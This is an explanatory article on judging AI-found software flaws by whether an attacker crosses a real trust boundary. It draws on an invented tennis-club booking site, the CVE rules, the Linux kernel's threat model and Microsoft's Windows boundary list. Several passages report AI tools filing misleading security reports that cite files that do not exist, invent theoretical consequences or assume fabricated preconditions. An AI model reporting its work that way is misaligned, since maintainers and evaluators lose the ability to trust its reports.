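# Grading AI-discovered vulnerabilities by whether they cross a real trust boundary

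## What counts as a trust boundary

A trust boundary is a point in a computer system where data or control passes between parties with different rights, and where the software must enforce the difference. For example, anyone can open a bank's login page, but only account holders can get past it. Security engineers use trust boundaries to separate software flaws that help an attacker from flaws that don't. AI systems now report thousands of flaws, and companies and researchers cite the totals as evidence of what the systems can do, but raw totals include both kinds of flaw.

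A *finding* is a flaw that a person or an AI system has reported but nobody has yet judged. A *bug* is behaviour that the developers did not intend, whether or not it matters for security. A *vulnerability* is a bug that lets an attacker do something the developers meant the system to prevent. Most of the difficulty in grading is in telling which bugs are vulnerabilities. *Antiproof* (2026), a paper on automatic vulnerability detection, counts a flaw as exploitable only if an untrusted party can reach it and use it to gain a new capability on a deployed system, such as reading a file, getting round a login or shutting a service down.

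### A booking site with four parties

Take an invented example, the website on which members of a tennis club book courts. Four parties meet there.

| Party | What it may do | What the site must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor, with no account | Read the court timetable | Seeing who booked a court |
| Member, logged in | Book courts, see their own bookings and phone number | Seeing or changing other members' details |
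| Administrator (the club secretary) | Manage all bookings and accounts, change settings, take the site offline | Running programs on the host machine |
| Host machine, on which the club rents space | Run this site and other customers' sites | Nothing: whoever controls the machine controls the site |

Trust boundaries run between visitors and members, between members and the secretary, and between the secretary and the machine. There is also one between any two members, because they have rights over different data. It is easy to overlook because both hold the same kind of account.

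The table is a small threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they control and what the software promises to protect. The places where an attacker might supply input, such as the search box, login form, booking page and settings page, make up the attack surface. How much of it an attacker can reach depends on their starting position, meaning the access and rights they have before using the flaw. A visitor can reach the search box and login form, while the secretary can reach nearly everything.

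Suppose an AI system reviews the site's code and files three findings. Each is a page long, names a source file, is labeled "high severity" and describes a missing check.

According to one report, any visitor can use the search box to get members' phone numbers from the timetable, because the search code never checks who is asking. The check exists in a shared file that the AI system did not read, so the flaw isn't real and the supposed attacker, a visitor, gains nothing.

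Another bug is on the settings page, where the site doesn't check a number that the secretary types in. An out-of-range value freezes the site until somebody restarts it. The bug is real, and a developer can reproduce it. But an attacker would already need the secretary's access, and the same page has a switch that takes the site offline, so the bug doesn't let them do anything they couldn't do before.

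The booking page finding is the serious one. The site does not check that a booking belongs to the member who asks for it, so any member can read other members' names and phone numbers, which the club promised to keep from them. This is a boundary crossing because the finding demonstrates that an ordinary member can gain access they did not have before and were not meant to get.

Of the AI system's three findings, two are true positives (findings that a reviewer confirmed as real) if "real" means that the code misbehaves, but only one is if "real" means that somebody gains something.

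Microsoft's "bug bar", a table for ranking security bugs, includes the same reasoning we applied to the settings page, which is that administrator scenarios "do not have security concerns by definition, but are still reliability issues". But an administrator can still cross a trust boundary. The secretary would cross one if the wild value let them run programs on the rented machine, next to other customers' sites. If the club owned the machine and the secretary administered it, that boundary wouldn't exist.

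### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a trust boundary grew out of threat modelling, the practice of examining a system's design for ways to attack it. Much of the early written work came from Microsoft, where Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, gave product teams a checklist of six kinds of threat called STRIDE: spoofing of identity, tampering with data, repudiation (doing something and being able to deny it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Elevation of privilege, in which an unprivileged user gains privileged access, is the closest precursor to the idea of crossing a trust boundary. Kohnfelder and Garg also wrote that when an administrator turns rogue, "there is very little we can do".

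The name came a little later. According to *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Howard and LeBlanc's *Writing Secure Code* defined trust boundaries in its 2003 edition but did not mention them in the 2002 one. By then, Microsoft's engineers were drawing systems as data-flow diagrams, with symbols for programs, stored data, flows of data and outside parties, and they added a dotted line for the boundary. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* describes the line as marking places where the two sides "operate at different privilege levels". *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, says more bluntly that "you don't trust what's on the other side", and calls trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram.

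Their worked example shows why. A firm's sales staff send accounting files to a central server, where a program analyses them and writes the results to a database. The flow from program to database lies inside the boundary. Hernan and colleagues write that a hardcore theorist would see no need to worry about this flow, while a hardcore practitioner would reply that anything can fail. They sympathise with both views but give priority to the exposed flow from the sales staff. They add that the database might be on a different machine, in which case the supposedly internal flow would be about as exposed as the other. A verdict that a flow crosses no boundary therefore depends on the accuracy of the system diagram.

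*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, compares the security of two versions of a system by counting opportunities for attack, such as open network connections and enabled guest accounts, and considering the access rights attached to each. Howard, Pincus and Wing rejected the two usual counts. Counting bugs misses those that nobody found, and treats a damaging bug that is easy to exploit like a harmless one that is hard to exploit. Counting how often a product appears in public security bulletins ignores how its owner has configured it.

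Their model also gives the difference between a bug and a vulnerability an exact form. Write Beh(M) for the set of all runs that a machine M can go through, step by step. Then

Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

contains every run of the real software that its designers did not intend. Howard and colleagues call any difference behind such a run a vulnerability, which makes their word about as wide as "bug". The attacker enters separately, as a second machine combined with the system, and with a goal, for example to control the host. An attack is a run that makes use of a vulnerability and ends in a state that satisfies the goal. The authors add an expectation: had the developers implemented the intended behaviour correctly, the attacker could not have reached the goal. The settings-page bug fails on exactly this point. Its freeze belongs to Vul, but on a site with no bugs at all the secretary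 could still take the site offline.

All of this assumes that someone has decided what the software is supposed to allow. For Windows, Microsoft publishes a list of the boundaries it means to defend and of components that people commonly mistake for boundaries. One entry, which covers the easily missed case in the tennis club example, bars users from accessing another user's data without authorisation. The Shostack blog objects to reading such lists as if a boundary exists only once a company commits to defending it. It would prefer that companies define a boundary, commit to it, and publicly abandon it if it proves no good. The dispute matters for grading because, if only the vendor's commitments count, a vendor could disqualify vulnerabilities by dropping the boundary they cross.

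A more recent post on the same blog, *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, drops the word "trust" because learners kept getting stuck on it. It points out that people use "boundary" for three things at once: a place, the policy that should hold there, and the mechanism that enforces the policy. On the site's booking page, the club has a policy (members see their own bookings) but no mechanism to enforce it. On the settings page, no policy forbids the secretary from stopping the site, so there is nothing to enforce.

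### What a CVE identifier records

AI-discovered vulnerabilities are sometimes counted in CVEs. A CVE is an identifier in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which gives each known vulnerability one name so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. The rules for assigning CVEs come fairly close to requiring that a flaw cross a trust boundary, but they leave gaps, so a CVE doesn't guarantee that it does.

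More than 530 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, can assign CVE identifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Many of them make the software they assign identifiers for. One authority, the code-hosting company GitHub, had published over 7,000 identifiers in 2026 by August. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authority whose remit best fits the product gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, direct another authority to assign an identifier.

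An authority should assign an identifier when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product falls within its remit. Behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. The rules give "an increase in access for an attacker" as an example of an impact. If the tennis club published its software, the booking-page flaw would qualify.

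The settings-page bug is less clear-cut than it should be, because it freezes the site and a decrease in availability is another of the examples. An authority that considered only the effect, and not who can cause it, might assign an identifier in good faith. Authorities should also accept a supplier's own judgement that a vulnerability exists. If an authority still cannot decide after a reasonable effort, it should err on the side of assigning an identifier, so that people have a name to use when they discuss the issue. This policy is sensible for naming issues, but it makes identifiers a poor basis for scoring. After an identifier is assigned, anyone may dispute the record, and an authority that decides no vulnerability exists may reject it.

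The lack of an identifier proves little either, since an authority may not assign one to a flaw that will stay private.

An identifier also doesn't rank a flaw's severity, which is judged separately, usually with a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is a trial scheme for AI companies that want to assign identifiers to what their models find. Under the pilot, any public disclosure that meets the criteria should get an identifier "regardless of severity level". But the pilot requires human validation and reproducible evidence, and it bars assignment where untrusted input could reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has no meaningful security relevance.

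At the CVE Program's (2026) online forum on AI-enabled discovery on 30 July 2026, Jerry Gamblin of the security firm Empirical Security argued that the programme exists to solve a naming problem, and that a growing catalogue is no sign of catastrophe. Ray Carney of Tenable, another security firm, said that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but that an organisation needs other information to know whether to fix it first.

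Participants also said they now receive bug reports presented as vulnerabilities, reports with no demonstrated security impact, and findings that ignore the product's trust or threat model. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described submissions that cite files and functions the project does not contain. Several participants added that obviously bad AI reports are becoming rarer, and that wrong reports now look professional. So the tennis club's three look-alike findings resemble the reports that participants ordinarily receive. The forum cannot show how common each kind of report is, because the comments came from volunteers and about half the participants worked in report intake and validation, where bad reports land. A minority had seen quality improve, with better proofs of concept (demonstrations that trigger the flaw).

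Chris Nims of the bank Capital One objected to this kind of analysis because engineers can spend longer working out whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. That is a good reason for the owner of the tennis site to just repair the settings page. It doesn't apply to an evaluator, who has no code to repair and needs to know whether the flaw is exploitable.

### Harm and skill

An evaluator may want to know how much harm a finding could do, or how much skill it took to find. A finding can rate high on one measure and low on the other. Harm depends on the attacker's starting position, what they gain, and how many real systems have the flaw. The evidence for skill is how hard the code is to analyze, who has already searched it, and how much help the AI system had.

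*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that was hard to find but appears to give an attacker little. Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, where Carlini and colleagues work, found the 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. Every human reviewer had missed it, and so had every fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large amounts of random input and watches for crashes. An attacker who supplies a video file can crash the program that decodes it, but Carlini and colleagues believe that anything beyond a crash would be hard to achieve. They conclude that the flaw is "not a critical severity vulnerability".

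The finding is therefore modest evidence of harm but strong evidence of skill, almost entirely because of the record of failed searches. Carlini and colleagues give a similar reason for testing on heavily audited code: other people have already removed the easy bugs, so those that remain are hard to find.

The FFmpeg flaw at least gives an outsider something, but a bug that crosses no boundary can also be evidence of skill. Suppose ten auditors had read the tennis club's settings page over the years and missed the freezing bug. An AI system that then found it would have shown real ability to read code, though the club's members would be in no more danger than before. The booking-page flaw could easily be the worst of the three for the club and the easiest to find, since a missing ownership check is among the first things a competent reviewer looks for. The invented search-box flaw does the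 club no harm and is evidence against the system's skill.

Evidence of skill becomes outdated faster than evidence of harm, because it depends on what counted as difficult at the time. Early in 2026, the Shostack blog post *Vulnerability Finding* discounted a series of AI discoveries because they came from "semi-hard targets" and included none in the Chrome browser or in OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program. By April, Carlini and colleagues were reporting vulnerabilities in every major browser.

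The same separation applies to whole test scores. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, treats capability measures as one kind of evidence, not as an estimate of how likely a real incident is. An evaluator measuring skill can therefore count the settings-page bug, with a note of who had searched that code before, but one measuring harm has to leave it out.

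## Fixing the attacker and the boundary before grading

A grader who has already read a finding can nearly always invent an attacker who would make it a vulnerability. For example, the bug in the tennis club's settings page lets the secretary freeze a site they could take offline anyway. If the grader imagines a deputy who is allowed to edit the settings but not to take the site offline, the bug gives that deputy a new power and becomes a vulnerability. The grader can also dismiss a finding by changing who trusts whom. If they decide that members of a small club all trust each other, the booking-page flaw that exposes members' phone numbers no longer crosses a trust boundary.

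The evaluator has to write the threat model before anyone sees the findings, much as medical researchers register what they will measure before a trial starts. This is more pressing with AI-written reports because they often include a case for a particular attacker and impact, and a grader with no fixed threat model will tend to adopt the one in the report.

A usable threat model states who the attacker is, what they control at the start, what the software promises to protect, which version and settings it runs with, and what is out of scope. For the tennis club, a paragraph is enough. The attacker is a member with an ordinary account who can send any input to the pages that members can open. The site must keep other members' details from the attacker and stay online. It runs the current release with default settings. Attacks that start with the secretary's password or physical access to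 the rented machine are out of scope.

If a feature is off by default, a flaw in it affects only the clubs that switched it on. A grader who tests with every feature on will therefore count vulnerabilities that most clubs don't have.

### What the Linux kernel promises

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, controls the hardware and keeps users and programs apart. Its developers had no document setting out their general threat model until May 2026, when one of them, Willy Tarreau, wrote one. In the patch that added it, *Documentation: security-bugs*, Tarreau (2026) explained that people were using automated tools to find bugs in random parts of the kernel and filing them as security reports, although most were ordinary bugs. He blamed this on a "lack of awareness" of the kernel's threat model, which is a little unfair to the reporters because they previously had no such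 document to consult.

Under the Linux kernel's threat model, ordinary users of the same machine can keep their files, their communications, and their programs' memory and activity private from one another. Linux divides an administrator's power into separate rights called *capabilities*. A user without elevated capabilities must not be able to change the kernel's settings or memory, grant rights they lack, or crash or hang the machine. Intercepting other users' network traffic requires the capability CAP_NET_ADMIN, and watching their programs requires CAP_SYS_PTRACE. The developers make these promises for the kernel's default settings on common processors, and they assume that the hardware behaves as specified.

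A bug reported as needing CAP_NET_ADMIN may be one that any user can trigger. Where the system allows it, an ordinary user can create a *user namespace*, a private area in which they hold every capability, but only over that area. Under the kernel's rules, such a bug counts as a vulnerability only if the user bypasses the restrictions that applied to them outside the namespace.

A long list of exclusions follows the promises. These four matter most for grading, and each has an exception that is easy to overlook.

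| Exclusion | What the developers leave out | When a bug counts anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Excess initial privileges | Actions by a user who already holds the rights to perform them | The user crosses a further boundary |
| Non-default configuration | Settings that explicitly increase exposure, debugging and experimental features, outdated versions | The bug also affects a maintained version in ordinary use |
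| Hardening failures | Getting past an extra protective measure | Somebody demonstrates a path to exploitation |
| Physical access | Attacks that need hands on the machine or special equipment | The owner has set up technology meant to stop such attacks |

The developers also exclude attacks that work only in laboratory conditions, small leaks where the attacker cannot choose the data, and, more contentiously, malicious file-system images. They leave out attacks that take far more effort than the gain justifies, and their example is building a working keyboard emulator to retrieve seven stray bytes. They still want reports of all these bugs where the kernel could do better, but they will handle them as ordinary bugs.

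Some of the wording is too loose for a grader to apply. One line excludes any issue that an administrator could mitigate "by setting proper permissions and limits". Read literally, this weakens the promise that ordinary users can't hang the machine, because limits would block many of the ways to hang it. A reader named Askar Safin raised a similar problem in June 2026. The document promises users a fair share of the machine's resources, so any unfairness in how the kernel divides processor time would seem to be a security bug. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, answered on the mailing list that the promise holds "within reason" and that readers should use their judgement.

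That answer is fine for maintainers, who can talk to each other. An evaluator who needs two graders to reach the same verdict should settle such points in writing beforehand, for instance by stating that locking other users out counts but slowing them down doesn't.

### Flaws that work only after another violation

The kernel developers classify a bug as a weakness, not a vulnerability, if it permits one violation only after the attacker has achieved another.

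Address randomisation shows how the rule works. The kernel places its code and data at unpredictable locations in memory so that an attacker who can corrupt memory doesn't know which locations to target. A bug that reveals those locations defeats this protection, but on its own it gives the attacker no access. It helps only an attacker who also has a memory-corruption flaw to exploit, so the developers call it a weakness, though they still want to fix it.

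An attacker who uses both flaws does cross the boundary. If an AI system demonstrates the two working together, the evaluator should grade the chain as one finding, measured from the attacker's position before the first step. If the evaluator graded the flaws separately, the location leak would score nothing and the other flaw might score too low. Counting each flaw as a vulnerability would double the score for a single gain.

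The rule also depends on the attacker's starting position in the threat model. Someone attacking from the internet usually has to break in before they can use a flaw that requires an account on the machine, so for them the flaw works only after another violation. The kernel's developers still count these flaws, because the attacker in their threat model is a user who already has an account. A grader who applied the rule without first fixing the attacker's starting position could dismiss most of the serious bugs in the kernel.

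### What the developers ask of AI-assisted reports

Kernel developers run a private mailing list for security reports, and they changed the guide to using it together with the threat model. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, as it stood in June 2026, asks reporters to consider whether an issue "actually crosses a trust boundary" on a correctly configured production system. The list also has a stricter requirement, since it is meant for bugs that are easy to exploit and pose an imminent threat to many users. An evaluator can adopt the boundary test and let the maintainers judge urgency, because a flaw can cross a trust boundary on only a few machines.

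Much of the guide concerns reports prepared with AI tools. The developers complain that these reports are too long and "go to great lengths inventing theoretical consequences". They want a short plain-text summary with a verifiable impact, such as any user being able to gain a particular capability. They ask reporters to have the tool read the threat model while it evaluates the bug, to have it produce a reproducer (a way to trigger the bug and confirm it), and to test the reproducer thoroughly. They also ask for a tested fix. If the fix depends on hardware too rare to test on, they consider the bug unlikely to be a security issue.

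The developers go further and reason that if nobody can reproduce an issue, nobody can exploit it, so it isn't a security bug. This rule works for an overloaded inbox but is too strong for grading. A failed reproduction may only mean that the reporter's tool wasn't good enough, so "unconfirmed" is a more accurate label than "false".

Reporters must also treat any bug found with AI help as public. The security team had noticed that several researchers tended to find the same such bugs, often on the same day, so secrecy protected little. Reporters should still withhold the reproducer until a maintainer asks for it. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the developers had revised the guide again for Linux 7.4 by the end of November. AI-found bugs now go through the public process with no embargo (an agreed period of secrecy), according to *Ignore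 Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026). For an evaluator, a bug that five people's tools find in one day is weak evidence that any one of the tools is exceptional.

### CVEs for kernel bug fixes

The kernel's CVEs will seem inconsistent with its threat model to someone who reads both. The kernel has assigned its own CVE identifiers since February 2024, through a team that works independently of the security-bug process. In the Linux kernel's *CVEs*, the team calls itself "overly cautious", reasoning that almost any bug at this level of a system might be exploitable and that developers often can't tell when they fix it.

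According to *Linux CVE assignment process* (Kroah-Hartman, 2026), three team members review every change that goes into a stable kernel release. One reads the changes in an email program, another asks language models about them and checks the answers, and the third combines text searches with manual review. If two of the three vote for a change, it gets a CVE. They vote for fixes to crashes that a user can trigger, memory errors, leaks of secrets and much else.

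They also vote to assign CVEs to fixes for warnings. The kernel normally logs a warning when it detects a problem and carries on, but some owners switch on a setting that makes every warning crash the machine at once. Kroah-Hartman estimates that a few billion small embedded systems and many servers use this setting, so any warning that a user can trigger gets a CVE. He writes that the total number of CVEs would drop greatly without the setting. An ordinary user who triggers the warning crosses a boundary if the setting is on, because the crash takes the system down for everybody, but only adds a line to a log if it is off. The CVE is the same in both cases, so only the configuration in the threat model can decide the grade.

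Kroah-Hartman would like to assign CVE identifiers to bugs that corrupt or lose people's data, but he thinks the CVE Program's definition forbids it.

The team also does not rate severity. Jones (2024), in *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned*, calls doing so impossible, because a flaw that is unreachable on one platform may be trivial to exploit on another, and a low-risk flaw might be a step in a longer attack. Jones, a member of the team, also denied that it assigns CVEs to everything. Between two kernel versions in early 2024, it had assigned 863 CVEs to 16,514 changes, about 5%. Critics, including some kernel developers, still complained that many of the CVEs did not correspond to real vulnerabilities, heise online reported in *Linux: Criticism, reasons and consequences of the CVE flood in the kernel*. By then the team had withdrawn around 100 of some 3,375 CVEs.

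AI tools have sharply increased the number of bugs with CVEs fixed in each Linux kernel release. The kernel's developers fixed about 500 per release on average from Linux 6.9 to 6.19, over 1,000 in 7.0 and over 1,500 in 7.2, according to Kroah-Hartman's figures in *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a report on the Russian site LINUX.ORG.RU. Many of these fixes were to old code, so a higher figure doesn't mean that the newer kernel is less safe.

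The most dramatic jump came from clearing a backlog. Schaumann (2026), in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, pointed out that the team had published 432 CVEs in under two days in July. Kroah-Hartman replied that the CVEs had been waiting for weeks, during conferences and vacations, until he found time on a weekend to work through the queue. Anyone measuring the pace of AI discovery by publication date would have wrongly recorded a sudden increase that Sunday.

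He added that an owner who compares the files named in each CVE with the files their own kernel uses will usually have to look at only about 10% of the CVEs. This filter tests whether the faulty code is present, so a bug that only an administrator can trigger still gets through.

In *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Alsawaf (2026), who works on the kernel at the Linux distributor CIQ, used several of Anthropic's Claude models to sort all 481 kernel CVEs published since 1 July by likely impact and real-world exposure. None seemed to be an industry-wide emergency. Nine were serious for people running particular hardware or services, and each of the other 472 got a one-line reason why it could wait. Many of those needed administrator rights, a debugging build or an unusual device. Alsawaf also checked whether combining any of the flaws would give an attacker more than each did alone, and found no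 established case.

Alsawaf was asking which of the 481 to patch urgently, so the nine should not be taken as the only ones that cross a trust boundary. Alsawaf set aside at least two real memory flaws in default configurations because they did not appear to give an attacker full control. A crash that any user can cause also breaks one of the kernel's guarantees without being an emergency. Still, the exercise shows that a kernel CVE is a poor indicator of harm. It usually means that two informed people thought the fix might matter to somebody's security. In the same discussion, Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but was speaking personally, defended assigning CVEs on this basis as the conservative choice when the team can't be certain.

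### Microsoft's list for Windows

The kernel's developers make broad promises and then make exceptions, whereas Microsoft names ten security boundaries in Windows and by default counts nothing else as one. The ten include those between an ordinary program and the kernel, between one user and another, between virtual machines, and between a website and a visitor's computer. Microsoft also names three non-boundaries. The best known is the line between an administrator and the kernel, which Microsoft doesn't defend because an administrator can already turn off security features and uninstall updates.

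The two approaches differ on findings that nobody foresaw. If an AI system finds a flaw in a forgotten component, the flaw counts under the kernel's rules if it breaks a promise and no exclusion covers it, but under Microsoft's only if it defeats the purpose of something on the list. A named list leaves graders less to argue about, but it will miss more flaws in places its writers never considered.

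Microsoft asks whether a reported flaw violates the goal of a boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to deserve an update. Only the first question belongs in a threat model. A flaw may cross a boundary without being severe enough for an update, and an evaluator who counted security updates would miss it.

Some of the security features also protect against attackers who are otherwise excluded. BitLocker, which encrypts a computer's disk, is meant to protect the data from somebody with physical access to the switched-off machine. A feature that Microsoft added to the list in May 2026 is meant to keep certain secret keys from an attacker with administrator rights. A grader should therefore check which protection a Windows finding breaks before dismissing it because it needs physical access or administrator rights.

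Microsoft does not promise updates by default for a further group of features, including address randomisation. It reasons, much as the kernel's developers do in their rule on weaknesses, that getting past one of these features poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker also needs a flaw in a real boundary or some other way in. Microsoft does name the sandbox for Windows apps as a boundary, so an escape from it counts as a full vulnerability, even though an outsider usually needs one flaw to get inside it and another to get out.

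SC Media reported in *Windows Update takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw* that researchers at the security firm SafeBreach objected to the list's exclusion of administrators. They argued that it leaves systems open to malicious software that first gains administrator rights and then disables the defences from inside the kernel. Microsoft's answer is that administrators control the machine anyway. That is true of the person who owns the machine, but it is less reassuring to a company whose security team relies on software in the kernel to notice a hijacked administrator account.

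Microsoft also reclassified a boundary in Windows called User Account Control, the prompt that asks for permission before a program makes system-wide changes. According to Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, it soon became clear that the prompt was not a hard boundary, and Microsoft downgraded it to a security feature. Fixing ways around it then stopped being a priority. Anyone counting vulnerabilities before and after that change would have seen a drop caused by the reclassification rather than by safer code.

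Microsoft later built a replacement, Administrator protection, and announced it as a new security boundary whose bugs it would fix. By December 2025 the company had disabled it because of a compatibility problem. The official list, last revised in May 2026, doesn't include it. An evaluator would therefore count a bypass of the feature if they relied on the announcement, but not if they relied on the list.

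### Whose threat model to use

The project's own document is the natural place to start because its writers know what the software is for and will decide whether to accept the reports. The document is also public, so AI systems and human graders can read the same text, and a wrong verdict can be traced to a misreading of it.

Many projects have no threat model document, and the kernel went without one for decades. New ones also need corrections. Tarreau wrote the first full draft of the kernel's document in three hours on 1 May. The *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst* (2026) records that on 13 May, four days after Tarreau submitted the patch, another developer corrected a passage that treated one capability as the only all-powerful one. Evaluators should therefore record the date of the version they used and check that it suits the deployment they care about. The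 kernel's developers exclude attacks with fake USB devices, but Kroah-Hartman acknowledged that Android cares about some of them, and told those who want a different default to send patches. A test of phones that used the general document would leave out attackers whom phone makers worry about.

And a project's document can be self-serving. Every exclusion saves its authors work, and a vendor also has a reputation to protect.

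An evaluator can avoid this by writing their own threat model, which they can fit to the question. If the question is whether an AI system could help criminals break into hospital systems, the attacker should be an outsider and the configuration should be the one hospitals run. But the evaluator may misunderstand the software and count intended behaviour as a flaw. They may also have interests of their own. An AI company that grades its own model's findings, and wants to show what the model can do, gains from defining the attacker generously, just as a vendor gains from defining it narrowly. Separate evaluators will also draw different boundaries, so nobody can compare their totals.

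Language-model agents can also work out the boundaries. *Antiproof* uses them because the systems it covers have no precise threat models. The agents read each system's official documentation and infer how people deploy it and where its trust boundaries lie. The attacker then controls whatever a realistic deployment receives across those boundaries, such as network requests. This is fast and treats every project alike, but documentation mostly explains how to make software work. An installation guide may never mention that the developers expect a firewall in front of the program, and an agent that misses this will put the attacker where the developers assumed no attacker could be. If similar models draw the boundary and search for flaws, they may well share the misunderstanding, and the finding will then look confirmed.

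The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports hundreds of open-source projects, has combined these approaches. According to its *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, it scanned 230 code repositories in three days in August 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Before the scan, 75 project committees, responsible for more than 180 repositories, wrote threat models using a template and an AI drafting aid. Each threat model listed which parts the project trusts by design, what it leaves to whoever runs the software, and what is out of scope. The foundation's security team then checked whether each threat model was correct and matched the code.

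Scans that used a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, because the AI system spent less effort rediscovering documented design decisions. The foundation also reports that maintainers had fewer findings outside the threat model to deal with, but gives no number. The saving is good evidence that the threat models changed what the scanner did, but weaker evidence that they made its verdicts correct, since a threat model that wrongly excluded half the program would also save money. Apache's committees could list assumptions they did not want to argue about again, and a self-serving exclusion would appear in that list. Review by a separate team guards against this and is the part of the process most worth copying.

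If a project has a threat model, an evaluator can adopt a dated copy and record any departures from it, with reasons, before the run. If it has none, an AI system can draft one for someone who knows the software to correct. If an exclusion is in serious dispute, it is better to grade the affected findings both ways and publish both totals, so readers can see how much of the result depends on, for example, Microsoft's view of administrators.

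### Exclusion lists and AI scanners

Many projects publish an *exclusion list*, the part of a security policy that names the kinds of report the project won't treat as vulnerabilities. It is often the first piece of a threat model that maintainers write, because they can draw on the bad reports they already have. The kernel's document began this way. In April 2026 Tarreau proposed one dense paragraph of exclusions, based on the general principle that an issue isn't a security bug if the reporter must "first undermine the system they are attacking". Kroah-Hartman suggested a separate file that could grow. Tarreau worried that nobody would read it, and Kroah-Hartman replied that AI tools are good at following links.

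A list of exclusions is more useful when it gives reasons. The kernel's developers exclude bugs that appear only with certain debugging features. They name three of these features and explain that they cause instability and are not for production use. With that explanation, a grader can classify a fourth feature of the same kind without guessing.

There is little evidence yet of how these lists affect AI scanners. Kroah-Hartman hoped the kernel's list would keep such tools "in check". According to the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'docs-7.1-fixes'*, the developers hurried it into Linux 7.1 "on the theory that some of the bug reporters might actually read" it. Apache's cost saving is the closest thing to a measurement, but it comes from whole threat models, not lists alone. There are also individual cases, such as a scan of the file-transfer tool curl in which the AI system read the project's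 list and demoted several of its own findings to ordinary bugs.

A scanner can also demote findings by mistake. The kernel project excludes actions by users who already have the necessary rights, but only if those actions cross no further boundary. A scanner that overlooks this condition will discard real vulnerabilities before anyone sees them. An evaluator should have the scanner keep its demoted findings and record which exclusion it applied to each. Someone should then check a sample.

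The exclusion list also affects comparisons between systems. Suppose one AI system had the list and filed ten reports, while another did not and filed forty. The first may have found the same forty bugs and correctly set thirty aside. An evaluator can't tell from the totals which system is better at finding vulnerabilities unless both had the same documents and the evaluator kept the discarded findings.

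## Checking that the attacker can reach the flaw

Once the threat model is fixed, the grader can check whether the attacker it describes can get to the faulty code. A flaw is *reachable* if attacker-controlled input can trigger it through an entry point that real deployments expose. The check has four steps, with the most demanding last.

1. Name the entry point, such as the page, network connection or file through which the input arrives.
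2. Say who controls the input there.
3. List every *precondition*, meaning anything that must already be true for the flaw to be usable, such as a login or a non-default setting.
4. Confirm the effect on a supported version in its default configuration.

On the tennis club's booking page, the entry point is the request for a booking's details, and any member can choose which booking to ask for. The only precondition is an ordinary account, which the threat model already gives the attacker. To confirm the flaw, the grader installs the current release, creates two member accounts and checks whether one can see the other's phone number. The search-box finding also passes the first three steps, since any visitor controls the search text and needs nothing else, but it fails when the grader tries it.

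Django, a widely used framework for building websites, has published similar rules. Its security team wants a demonstration that runs on supported versions and could plausibly occur in a production website. The demonstration can't send a request body larger than 2.5 MB, which Django refuses by default. A flaw that needs an uncommon setting still counts, but the team rates its severity as low.

Testing the wrong version can also hide a real vulnerability. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents whether known flaws in libraries endangered the applications that used them. In nine of the 32 reviewed assessments where the right answer was yes, the agent examined newer code that no longer had the flaw and wrongly cleared the application.

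### Four reports with invented preconditions

In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, the developer defnull describes four reports he received. Each assumed an earlier break-in or somebody else's mistake and presented the consequences as a flaw in the software. Defnull is Marcel Hellkamp, author of the Python web framework Bottle, according to the *Contact* page on Bottle's website.

One reported vulnerability involved a web application that serves files from a public folder. If the folder held a symbolic link (a pointer to a file elsewhere) to the machine's list of accounts, any visitor might be able to read the list. The link is an invented precondition, because a visitor has no way to put it there. Without the link, the application publishes only what its owner put in the folder.

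Another was about a function that lets website developers add headers, which are lines of technical information, to the responses they send. An outsider could tamper with what other visitors receive, but only if a developer passed the outsider's text to the function unchecked and the server software also let forbidden characters through. Otherwise, the function adds the headers developers ask for. A check against misuse might be worth adding, but Hellkamp argues that its absence isn't automatically a vulnerability.

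This distinction can be subtle. In 2016 Bottle itself received a CVE because its redirect function, which sends a visitor to another address, didn't filter out line breaks (*CVE-2016-9964*, INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, 2016). An outsider could use the flaw to add headers to a site's response. Here too, a developer has to pass on the outsider's text, but that is ordinary use because many websites redirect visitors to an address that came from the visitor's own browser.

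The leaked-key report was about an application that used a secret key to sign its cookies, the small pieces of data that a browser stores and sends back. The signature let the application notice any alteration. Anyone with the key could forge cookies, and because the application unpacked cookies unsafely, a forged one could give an attacker control of the server. The leak is the invented precondition, but the unsafe unpacking is a real bug that would make an actual leak much worse. Hellkamp thinks a real bug that drastically worsens another common bug deserves a fix, though usually not a CVE. The unsafe unpacking is a weakness under the kernel developers' rule on flaws that work only after another violation.

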